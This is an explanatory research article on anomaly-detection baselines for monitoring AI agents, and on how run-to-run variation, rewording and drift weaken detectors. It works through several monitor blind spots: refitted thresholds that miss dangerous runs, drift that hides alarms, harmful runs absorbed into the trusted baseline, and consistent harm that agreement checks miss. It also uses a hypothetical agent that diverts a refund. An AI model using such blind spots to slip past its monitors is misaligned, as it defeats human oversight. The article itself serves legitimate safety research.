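# Anomaly Detection Baselines for AI Agents with Unstable Behavior

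## What a baseline is and how unstable behavior weakens it

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that differ markedly from the usual ones. Banks use it to catch card fraud, and network operators use it to catch intruders. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Applying anomaly detection to an agent means building a baseline, which is a model of how the agent normally behaves, and then flagging the runs that depart from it. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to list every harmful act in advance, but it assumes that the agent's normal behavior is stable. Many agents act differently when the same task is repeated or reworded, stray on long tasks, and change whenever a developer updates the model or its tools.

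### From a run to an alarm

Suppose an airline uses an agent to answer customers. A customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, issues the refund and confirms it. The ordered record of the run's steps, tool calls, arguments and observations is a trajectory. The airline collects trajectories that it has reason to regard as normal, perhaps because the bookings database ended in the right state, and these form the trusted set. The baseline is the detector's model of normal behavior, fitted to the trusted set. The detector gives each new run, or each step of it, an anomaly score that measures how far it is from the baseline, and flags whatever scores above a threshold.

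Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector of this kind from successful runs alone. They record the model's internal state at each step, compute the average state over these trusted runs, and score every new step by its distance from that average. A run's score is the highest score among its steps. They choose α, the share of good runs that the detector may flag by mistake, and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted runs' scores. With α at 10%, nine in ten trusted runs fall below the threshold. Because the detector is fit only to trusted runs, anything the agent did in them counts as normal, including erratic habits.

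Four measures describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, and recall is the share of anomalous cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are anomalous. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

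An anomalous run is not always dangerous. If the airline's agent calls the wrong tool, apologizes and passes the customer to a human, the run has failed and may look odd, but nobody has been harmed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. It also warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share. If the trusted set is full of such conduct, the baseline will include it as normal behavior.

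### What detectors read

A behavioral detector reads the agent's actions, tool calls and text. Its baseline can be as simple as a set of frequencies. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes each trajectory by 211 features of its actions, such as how often each kind of action occurs, which kinds share a step, which follow one another, and whether they come early or late. The paper's aim was to compare the habits of different models, but a detector could use the same features. Other behavioral detectors compare the trajectory with the task. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), for example, tests the idea that an anomaly is a mismatch between the two. A sequence of steps that is ordinary for a refund would be out of place when the customer only wants another seat.

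An activation-based detector reads the model's activations, the numerical states inside the network while it processes text. Activations can change before the model's visible actions do. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, looks for outputs that come from unusual internal processes, even when the outputs look ordinary. For example, a model may issue a correct refund in two runs, in one because it applied the fare rules and in the other because it reacted to a phrase hidden in the customer's message. A behavioral detector that reads only the actions cannot distinguish these runs. In practice the categories overlap, since many mechanistic detectors use activations.

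Activations come as long lists of numbers. One reading from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Naagarajan and Streif used has 4,096 of them. Plain distance from the average is a poor guide to how unusual such a list is, because some numbers vary widely in normal operation, others hardly move, and many move together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for all of this. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compute it from the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. For a new list of activations x, the distance is

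D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The term x − μ is the departure from the mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, shrinks the departure in directions where normal activations vary a lot and enlarges it where they vary little. When x is a single number, D is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. When x is two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But (2, −2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8.9, compared with about 2.1 for (2, 2), because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

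The formula shows one way instability weakens a detector. If trusted runs vary widely in some direction, Σ is large there, and a dangerous run that departs in that direction gets a small distance. A departure in a direction where the agent is steady still stands out. So the damage depends on whether dangerous runs differ from normal runs in the same ways that normal runs differ from each other.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate in practice, because for 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and trusted sets are often small. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 trusted runs in their main test. They divide each number by its own standard deviation and ignore the correlations. This is workable with little data, but it would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score.

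### Four sources of instability

Run-to-run variation is the difference between runs of the same agent on an identical task. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed, and the runs still varied. They suggest floating-point rounding and changes in server load as possible causes. How much this variation affects a detector depends on which data the detector uses. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers ten runs per task, reports that agents repeated the same sequence of tools more consistently than the same arguments. A baseline of tool sequences therefore starts with less noise than a baseline of arguments.

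Prompt sensitivity is a change in behavior caused by rewording a request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rewording can affect activation-based detectors even when the agent takes the same actions, because different words produce different activations.

An agent's runs can also diverge more as tasks get longer. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) describes a cascade in which an early divergence compounds into a very different outcome later in the run. In a simple model where each step adds an independent deviation with the same variance, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a task four times as long has twice the spread. The spread would grow faster if deviations compounded, and more slowly if the agent noticed and corrected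 its mistakes.

Drift is change over time in the agent, its tools or its tasks that moves normal behavior away from the baseline. It can happen when a company migrates a database, a supplier renames the fields in its interface, or a developer swaps in a new model. A baseline is stale if it was fitted before such a change and is still in use afterward. The same problem has long affected computer security. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s were obsolete within two years of release but stayed in wide use for more than a decade.

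The effect of these sources of variation on a detector depends on whether the trusted set already contains them. If all the trusted runs began with the same wording, a new wording shifts the scores outside the range the baseline covers, which will probably cause a false alarm. If the trusted runs included many wordings, their scores are more spread out, so the baseline is broad enough to cover the new wording but may also be broad enough to cover dangerous behavior.

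### Spread and shift in numbers

To illustrate these effects, suppose a detector subtracts the trusted mean from every score and divides by the trusted standard deviation, so that normal runs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that their scores follow a bell curve, written N(0,1), and that dangerous runs follow N(3,1), the same curve moved up by 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of normal runs. These numbers are not from a real detector, and real scores may not follow a bell curve.

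| Condition | Normal scores (mean, standard deviation) | Dangerous scores (mean, standard deviation) | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Normal spread doubles, old threshold | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 2.33 | 12% | 75% |
| Normal spread doubles, threshold refitted | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 4.65 | 1% | 5% |
| Both spreads double, threshold refitted | 0, 2 | 3, 2 | 4.65 | 1% | 20% |
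| Normal scores drift up by 1, old threshold | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.33 | 9% | 75% |
| Both drift down by 1, old threshold | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 37% |

When the agent becomes more erratic, the operator first sees more alarms. Refitting the threshold brings false alarms back to 1% of normal runs, but it raises the threshold to 4.65, well above the average score of a dangerous run. Recall falls from 75% to 5%. If the scores of dangerous runs also spread out, recall falls only to 20%, because some of those scores are then very high. In both cases, refitting reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more dangerous runs, and the operator can't see this from the alarm rate.

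When normal scores drift upward, false alarms rise ninefold, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. A downward drift of all scores is harder to notice because false alarms almost vanish, so the detector seems to have improved even though recall has fallen by half.

The same losses may not show up in AUROC. The original detector has an AUROC of about 0.98. When only the normal spread doubles, AUROC is still about 0.91, although recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls to 5%. When both groups drift down together, AUROC does not change, because the ranking of normal and dangerous runs stays the same. A high AUROC therefore shows that a score contains information about danger, but not that a particular threshold catches many dangerous runs.

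### Rare dangers and long runs

Dangerous runs are presumably rare, which lowers precision even when the agent's behavior is stable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are dangerous. The original detector catches 75 of them and also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 runs, so its precision is 75 out of 1,074, about 7%. With the normal spread doubled and the threshold refitted, the detector catches 5 dangerous runs among roughly 1,000 alarms, a precision of about 0.5%. Naagarajan and Streif, who were detecting failure rather than danger, faced the same problem and concluded that such a monitor should rank runs for human review.

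Harmless failures make precision worse. Suppose that 10,000 of the 99,900 runs fail harmlessly, and that their scores average 2 because a failing agent does unusual things. The detector flags about 3,700 of them. Precision for dangerous runs drops to about 1.6%, though most of the alarms would be useful to someone looking for failures.

Longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a detector checks every step with a 1% false-positive rate, and the steps are independent, 63% of normal 100-step runs trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To get back to 1% per run, the operator must lower the rate to about 0.01% per step, which puts the threshold at 3.72 if normal scores follow N(0,1). A dangerous step with a score drawn from N(3,1) then exceeds the threshold only 24% of the time.

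Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that has started down an odd path tends to stay on it for a while, so its false alarms cluster and fewer than 63% of runs are affected. Naagarajan and Streif take the highest step score in each trusted run and set the threshold on those maxima, which gives the right rate per run without assuming independence. That rate holds only while new runs are about as long as the trusted ones. If steps were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of 100-step runs would flag about 5% of 500-step runs, even if the agent were no more erratic at step 500 than at step 1.

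### How much context can explain

Operators usually record a good deal besides the score, such as the task, the prompt, the available tools and the model version. Call this recorded context c and the anomaly score s. The law of total variance, an identity from probability theory, splits the variance of the score (its squared standard deviation) into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s|c)] + Var(E[s|c])

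E stands for an average. Var(s|c) is the variance among runs that share a context, so E[Var(s|c)] is the average variance within contexts. E[s|c] is the mean score in one context, and Var(E[s|c]) measures how far apart those means are. For example, refunds might all score close to 2 and seat changes close to −2, in which case the variance within each context is small but the means are far apart.

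A detector conditions on context when it compares a run only with trusted runs from the same context. The simplest way is to subtract the context's mean from the score. This removes Var(E[s|c]), the variance between contexts, and leaves the variance within them. In the worked example, the doubled standard deviation gives a variance of 4. Suppose 1 of this is within contexts and 3 is between them. Without conditioning, recall is about 20%, because dangerous runs also vary between contexts. After the subtraction, the standard deviation is 1 again, the threshold returns to 2.33 above the context's mean, and recall returns to 75%. This assumes that dangerous runs score, on average, 3 above the mean for their own context.

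If context explained only half of the variance, recall would reach about 42%, and if it explained a quarter, about 28%. So recall for any unstable agent depends on how much of its variation recorded context can explain.

Researchers have applied the same decomposition to language models, mostly to measure performance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation among a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, which can be measured directly by asking the question repeatedly. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web search and several steps of work. Differences between questions explained 30% to 77% of the variance in whether the answer was correct, depending on the model and the difficulty. If the variance of the scores in the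 worked example divided in those proportions, conditioning on the task would give a recall of anywhere from 30% to 80%. This range is a rough indication at best, because correctness measures failure rather than anomaly.

The share also depends on what the score measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the outputs were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they contained. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) breaks down a score used for detection, the log-likelihood that a model assigns to a text. The average log-likelihood is lower in contexts that leave the model more choice about what to write, so part of the score's noise reflects the context rather than the text's source. A detector with access to the context can subtract that part.

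How finely the operator defines a context also matters. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded and distorted benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. The changes accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open-weight models tested and for more than about a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each version ran only once and chance differences between runs count as effects of wording. If a detector records only the task, this variation stays within the context and conditioning does not remove it. A detector that records the exact wording could remove it in principle, but customers seldom repeat a sentence word for word, and a context without trusted runs has no mean to subtract. Having few trusted runs per context also lowers recall. With four in each, error in the estimated means alone reduces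 it from 75% to about 64% in the example.

One way around the shortage is to estimate the effect of each part of the context separately. Zhao and colleagues model every feature of a trajectory as an overall mean plus an effect of the task category, an effect of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), an effect of the model, and a residual. They then subtract the task and harness effects. This method can adjust for a combination of task and harness that never occurred in the data, as long as each occurred somewhere. It assumes that a harness shifts a feature by the same amount on every task.

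A good deal of variation seems to remain after the adjustment. For Zhao and colleagues to keep a feature, differences between models had to account for at least 10% of its remaining variance, among other tests, so up to 90% could lie among trajectories of a single model. However, their 12 task categories are broad, so some of that variance must come from differences between individual tasks, which a more detailed record of the tasks could capture.

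Conditioning can also hide the behavior a detector is meant to find. If one kind of prompt nearly always leads the agent to do harm, and such runs were included in the trusted set by mistake, the mean for that context is already high, so subtracting it makes each harmful run look ordinary. Drift causes a similar problem. An operator can treat the model version as part of the context, but a new version starts with no trusted runs, and a baseline that updates from recent runs will treat whatever those runs contain as normal.

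## How much an agent varies when a task is repeated or reworded

Recorded context can explain only some of an agent's variation. To measure the rest, researchers run the agent many times on the same prompt, so that every run starts with the same recorded context. They then reword the prompt to measure how much variation the wording adds.

### Repeating the same task

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. All 8,000 runs used a temperature of 0.7 and the same simple agent, which alternated between reasoning and acting. The agent had tools to search for document titles, fetch a document and submit the answer. The ten runs of each question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini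 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

When runs diverged also depended on the model. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 19% across all four models. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. This fits Llama, which answered 72% of early-diverging questions correctly and 86% of late-diverging ones, but early divergence is not a general rule across the models.

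Setting the temperature to zero stopped the variation in some models. In a smaller test with 20 questions, each run five times, Claude and Gemini averaged one distinct sequence per question at zero, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. Gemini at first produced identical sequences in over 99% of runs even at 0.7, because the provider's interface did not fully apply the temperature. Mehta fixed this by changing a second sampling setting. An operator who changed that setting on a live agent could make its baseline outdated without changing the model, tools or prompt.

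Mehta repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, where the agent could run any shell command. Each model made five runs on each of 50 tasks. The standard deviation of the step count was 18% of the mean for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama. The models ranked in the same order on HotpotQA, and Mehta takes this as a sign that consistency is a stable property of a model. With only four models, two random orderings would agree one time in 24, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Mehta had success rates for only ten of the 50 tasks, so the check also doesn't establish that inconsistent coding runs fail more often. The results do suggest that a threshold fitted to Claude's runs would be too tight for Llama's.

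Newer models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on GAIA and on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. They measured the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency was modest across all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones, perhaps because large models can solve a task in more ways. The agents took similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so a baseline built on how often each action occurs should be less noisy than one built on the order of actions.

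### Tool names and arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* divides an agent's behavior into layers. The structural layer is the sequence of tool names, the argument layer is the set of values the agent passes to each tool, and the output layer is the final reply. The paper's hypothesis was that agents would be much more consistent in the structural layer than in the argument layer, because training gives a clearer signal about which procedure to follow than about how to fill in the details.

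The test used 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact, scheduling a meeting or adding up figures from emails. Each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ran every task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for 1,140 runs in all. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model.

For two runs with tool-name sequences s and s′, structural similarity is

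1 − EditDistance(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and |s| is the number of calls in s. Two four-call runs that differ in one tool have a similarity of 0.75. For arguments, the paper divides the number of values that the two calls at each step share by the number that appear in either call, then averages the results.

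The hypothesis held. Mean structural consistency was 0.87 and mean argument consistency was 0.69, and structural consistency was higher in every model and task category. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered structural consistency from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52.

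Some of the gap comes from how the paper measures consistency. Argument overlap is zero wherever two runs call different tools, so a structural difference lowers both scores. The comparison also treats "Alice" and "alice" as different values, even when the tool ignores case. All six models predate GPT-5, so current agents may be more or less consistent in both layers.

About 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, and the paper recommends a lightweight monitor that checks only the first two tool calls. However, the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 calls for easy ones and 3.0 for hard ones, so most runs had few later steps in which to diverge. A monitor that stopped after two calls would also miss any harm in the third.

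The layers also differed in how well they predicted success. When structural consistency was high, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it was low. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness, and the paper calls variation in arguments benign. That conclusion applies only to success on these tasks. Variation in arguments could still be dangerous, because a single argument can determine whether an action is harmful.

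### The same tools with a dangerous target

Suppose the airline's refund takes four tool calls, one for each step, and the confirmation is an email. The calls that find the booking and read the fare rules take one argument each. The refund call takes a booking number, an amount, an account and a note, and the email call takes an address, a subject and a body. The table uses the measures from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* to compare three later runs with an earlier, normal run for the same customer. All three reword the note and the email's subject and body. One harmless run also writes the fare name in lower case, and the dangerous run pays the refund into a stranger's account.

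| Later run | Tool-name similarity | Find booking | Read fare rules | Issue refund | Send email | Mean argument overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, reworded text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Harmless, reworded text and lower-case fare | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Dangerous, reworded text and wrong account | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

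A baseline of tool names can't separate these runs, since all three match the normal run exactly. A baseline of mean argument overlap does detect the wrong account, but it scores the dangerous run as more normal than one of the harmless ones, so any threshold strict enough to flag the theft would also flag the lower-case fare.

The operator could give each argument its own baseline. The note and the email change in almost every run, so new wording there means little. The refund account always matches the account on the booking, so a mismatch stands out however much the other text varies. The detector would have to compare the two accounts, because the account number is different for every customer. But an operator who knows to make that comparison could block mismatched payments without anomaly detection. Harmful details in free text are harder to catch. If the agent put another passenger's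 passport number in the body of an email, the passport number would be in the argument that normally varies most.

### Rewording the request

Most research on prompt sensitivity has used tasks with a single question and answer, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. An agent that misreads a prompt can carry the error into every later action.

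Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared two ways of rewriting a task across ten models and three benchmarks. They either changed the words, through paraphrases or synonyms, or changed only the presentation, by reordering or reformatting the material or adding distractions. They matched the two sets of changes for severity. Changing the words altered the agents' answers more often, by 19.7 percentage points on average, and it had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. Without the Qwen models, the average difference was 11.1 points. Chance variation between runs should affect both kinds of rewriting about equally and so mostly cancel out, which suggests that wording has an effect of its own. The comparison covers only the agents' answers, so their actions may have changed by more or less.

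Rabanser and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each task. They measured prompt robustness as accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This score varied substantially between models, although most of the same models handled tool failures and changed data formats well. The latest models improved modestly. The ratio can hide instability that would matter to a detector. An agent that solved one half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half after rewording would score 1, even though every outcome had changed.

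Wording can also change safety-relevant behavior. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examines self-directed agents in simulated public services, using prompts that give them freedom or no goal at all. In a pilot of 80 runs on two models, rewording the prompt reduced one model's probing of boundaries from about three turns per run to almost none. A detector fitted under the original wording would therefore probably ignore the probing, while one fitted under the new wording might flag it. The effect is probably smaller for a specific request, such as a refund, because these prompts leave an unusual amount up to the agent.

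Rewording a task can cause errors in the software around an agent even when the agent itself handles the new wording well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested two gates, which are rule-based checks that match each request to a step in the task and block steps that are complete or not yet due. New phrasings made no significant difference to an agent that worked from the plain transcript, but they lowered the scores of both gates. The rules chose the wrong step in only about 2% of cases, nearly all of them because "the major equipment acquisition" was matched to a neighboring step instead of the main equipment order. A behavioral detector that compares text with a baseline could likewise raise a false alarm over new wording when the agent's behavior has not changed.

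### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method ignores what the model writes and takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a multiple-choice benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

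Some sensitivity to wording remained in their human check, in which annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions received the same verdict every time, while the verdict on the other 27% changed under at least one template. On GPQA Diamond the share was 48%. The models always chose their most likely words, so chance should have played little part. Average accuracy can stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the changes don't cancel out for an anomaly detector, which scores individual runs.

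*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that a language model acting as judge may be sensitive to its own prompt, and that researchers should measure this before they rely on it. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a different judge, but changing the judge doesn't test the wording of its instructions. Romanou and colleagues asked models to write the letter of the answer to multiple-choice questions, instead of using probability scoring. Even so, the most damaging typos and spacing changes lowered average accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by about one point or less, although GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7 points. The two studies therefore largely agree that paraphrasing has a small effect on average accuracy.

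For agents, the scoring problem arises mainly in the argument layer. A refund either reaches the right account or does not, but the same date can be written in several formats. Converting names, dates and capitalization to a standard form before the comparison removes these false differences. In the refund example, this would raise the lower-case run's score from 0.45 to 0.70, leaving the dangerous run, at 0.63, as the most unusual of the three. The margin is narrow enough that one more harmless difference in another run could erase it.

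### Separating wording from chance

Researchers have to repeat runs as well as reword prompts to distinguish the effect of wording from chance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which studies survey-style questions rather than agents, uses ten runs of one wording to estimate chance variation and 30 wordings at a temperature of zero to estimate the effect of the prompt. This takes fewer runs than repeating every wording, but some models still vary at a temperature of zero, as Llama did in Mehta's test, so the estimate for wording includes some chance variation. The design also measures chance variation for only one wording, and other wordings may produce more or less of it.

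In the education scenario of *Read and Ignore*, the wording of the prompt affected how much a Qwen model's behavior varied by chance from run to run. The model stated a need for an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, but in none under one rewording and in all under another.

Variance decomposition measures how much of this variation is due to wording. A yes-or-no behavior with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.24 under the original prompt and zero under the other two, so the average variance within wordings is 0.08. If the three prompts are equally common, the behavior occurs in 53% of runs and the total variance is about 0.25. Wording therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance. The pilot was small and this is one of its most extreme results, so the proportion is only an illustration.

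Other behavior can vary more between repeated runs of one prompt than between prompts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas per output, about eight times the share that the prompt explained. None of these studies divides the variance of an agent's tool calls in this way. To find out whether conditioning on wording would help, an operator would have to run several wordings of a typical task several times each.

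### Inconsistency as a warning signal

Instability can also be useful, since disagreement between runs may indicate that a task is going wrong. Mehta found that agents were more often correct on questions where the ten runs produced at most two distinct action sequences than on those where they produced four or more. Mehta also used this disagreement to predict whether the majority answer was wrong. In the table, precision and recall refer to wrong answers, not to dangerous actions.

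| Model | Correct, at most two sequences | Correct, four or more sequences | AUROC for failure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 | 24% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 | 36% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% | 0.78 | 72% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% | 0.71 | 45% | 50% |

These AUROCs come from whichever measure of disagreement worked best for each model, which probably makes them slightly too high. Disagreement still worked better than asking the models how confident they were. On a common set of 100 questions, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models compared, while stated confidence had 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing.

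Much of the link between inconsistency and error comes from difficulty, since hard questions cause both. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and essentially zero for Claude. The role of difficulty may not matter to an operator who only wants to find unreliable tasks. When Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points to 87–88%, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The same rule raised Gemini's accuracy by about one point.

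On 5.5% to 10% of questions, the agent behaved consistently, following at most two action sequences, but its majority answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, and Mehta's figures imply about 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini. This share was larger for the more consistent models. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because they were written differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that such mismatches account for about 30% of the consistent wrong answers on hard questions.

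Three runs of a task cost three times as much as one, and repeating a task is also difficult when the agent's actions have real effects. Three runs of a refund task could pay the customer three times unless two of them used a copy of the system. Mehta's analysis assumes that runs are independent, but they would not be if an earlier run had changed a shared database. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. The guaranteed margin of error at 95% confidence is 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is still 0.30 after 20 runs.

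Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, estimate disagreement without repeating a live task. They start two independent runs from the same point in a conversation and compare the actions at each step. A classifier assigns 0 to equivalent actions, 1 to contradictory ones and 0.5 to unclear cases. Recursive Semantic Divergence is the expected total, with less weight on later steps:

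U(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

Here, s is the conversation so far, aₜ and a′ₜ are the two runs' actions t steps later, d is the classifier's value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a contradiction in the first action adds 1 to the total, and one in the tenth action adds 0.39. Abichandani and colleagues train a small network on pairs of past runs to predict U from the conversation alone, so a live agent needs only one run. The network may need retraining for each new domain.

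Abichandani and colleagues used the score as a reward to train agents to act more consistently. On ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's measured divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.32, but on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, it stayed at about 0.87. Each test covered only eight tasks. In one τ²-bench task, training reduced the spread of outcomes by making the agent fail more often, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish consistent failure from consistent success. They prove that if U is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's next actions are equivalent to one another, but those actions could all be harmful.

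The same limitation applies to any warning based on disagreement. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability p on each run of a task, and its runs are otherwise identical. The chance that three independent runs disagree is 3p(1 − p). This is 75% when p is one half but only about 3% when p is 1%, so three runs will usually miss a rare harm. The chance is zero when p is 1, so if the airline's agent paid every refund into the same wrong account, repeated runs would agree and give no warning.

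## Whether longer tasks make agents' failures more erratic

An agent that pays every refund into the same wrong account fails consistently, while one that picks a different wrong account each time, or sometimes doesn't pay at all, fails erratically. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of language models' error is consistent and how much is erratic, and found that errors become more erratic as models reason longer and take more actions. The measure covers final outcomes, though, and a detector often has to judge the steps that lead to them.

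### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, give a model the same task many times and compare the results with a known target. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Over a set of questions qᵢ it is

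Error-incoherence = Σᵢ Variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ Error(qᵢ)

A value of 0 means the model never departs from its average behavior, so all its errors are systematic. Because the measure is a ratio, a model can make fewer errors than another and still score higher.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure compares probabilities. Let y be the correct answer, f the probabilities the model gives to the options in one run, and f̄ the normalized geometric average of f over all runs. Then

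E[CE(y, f)] = D_KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[D_KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues got similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences and is easier to work out by hand. The table applies the Brier score to a question with four options, and the model picks one option in each run.

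| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three wrong options, equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four options, equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correct in 90% of runs, the same wrong option in 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, yet it makes the same mistake every time it errs. If the airline's agent paid the same stranger in 10% of runs and the right customer in the rest, it would also score 0.90, even though a detector would need to recognize only one pattern.

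On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, the outcome of a run is a list of unit tests that pass or fail. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, the measure is roughly the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another. A test that fails in all 30 runs counts as pure bias, even if the agent wrote 30 different faulty patches and a behavioral detector that read them would rate it as very erratic.

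### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety-related attitudes such as self-preservation. They collected at least 30 answers or runs for each. A coding run could last no more than an hour or 250 messages, so the results don't cover agents that work for days.

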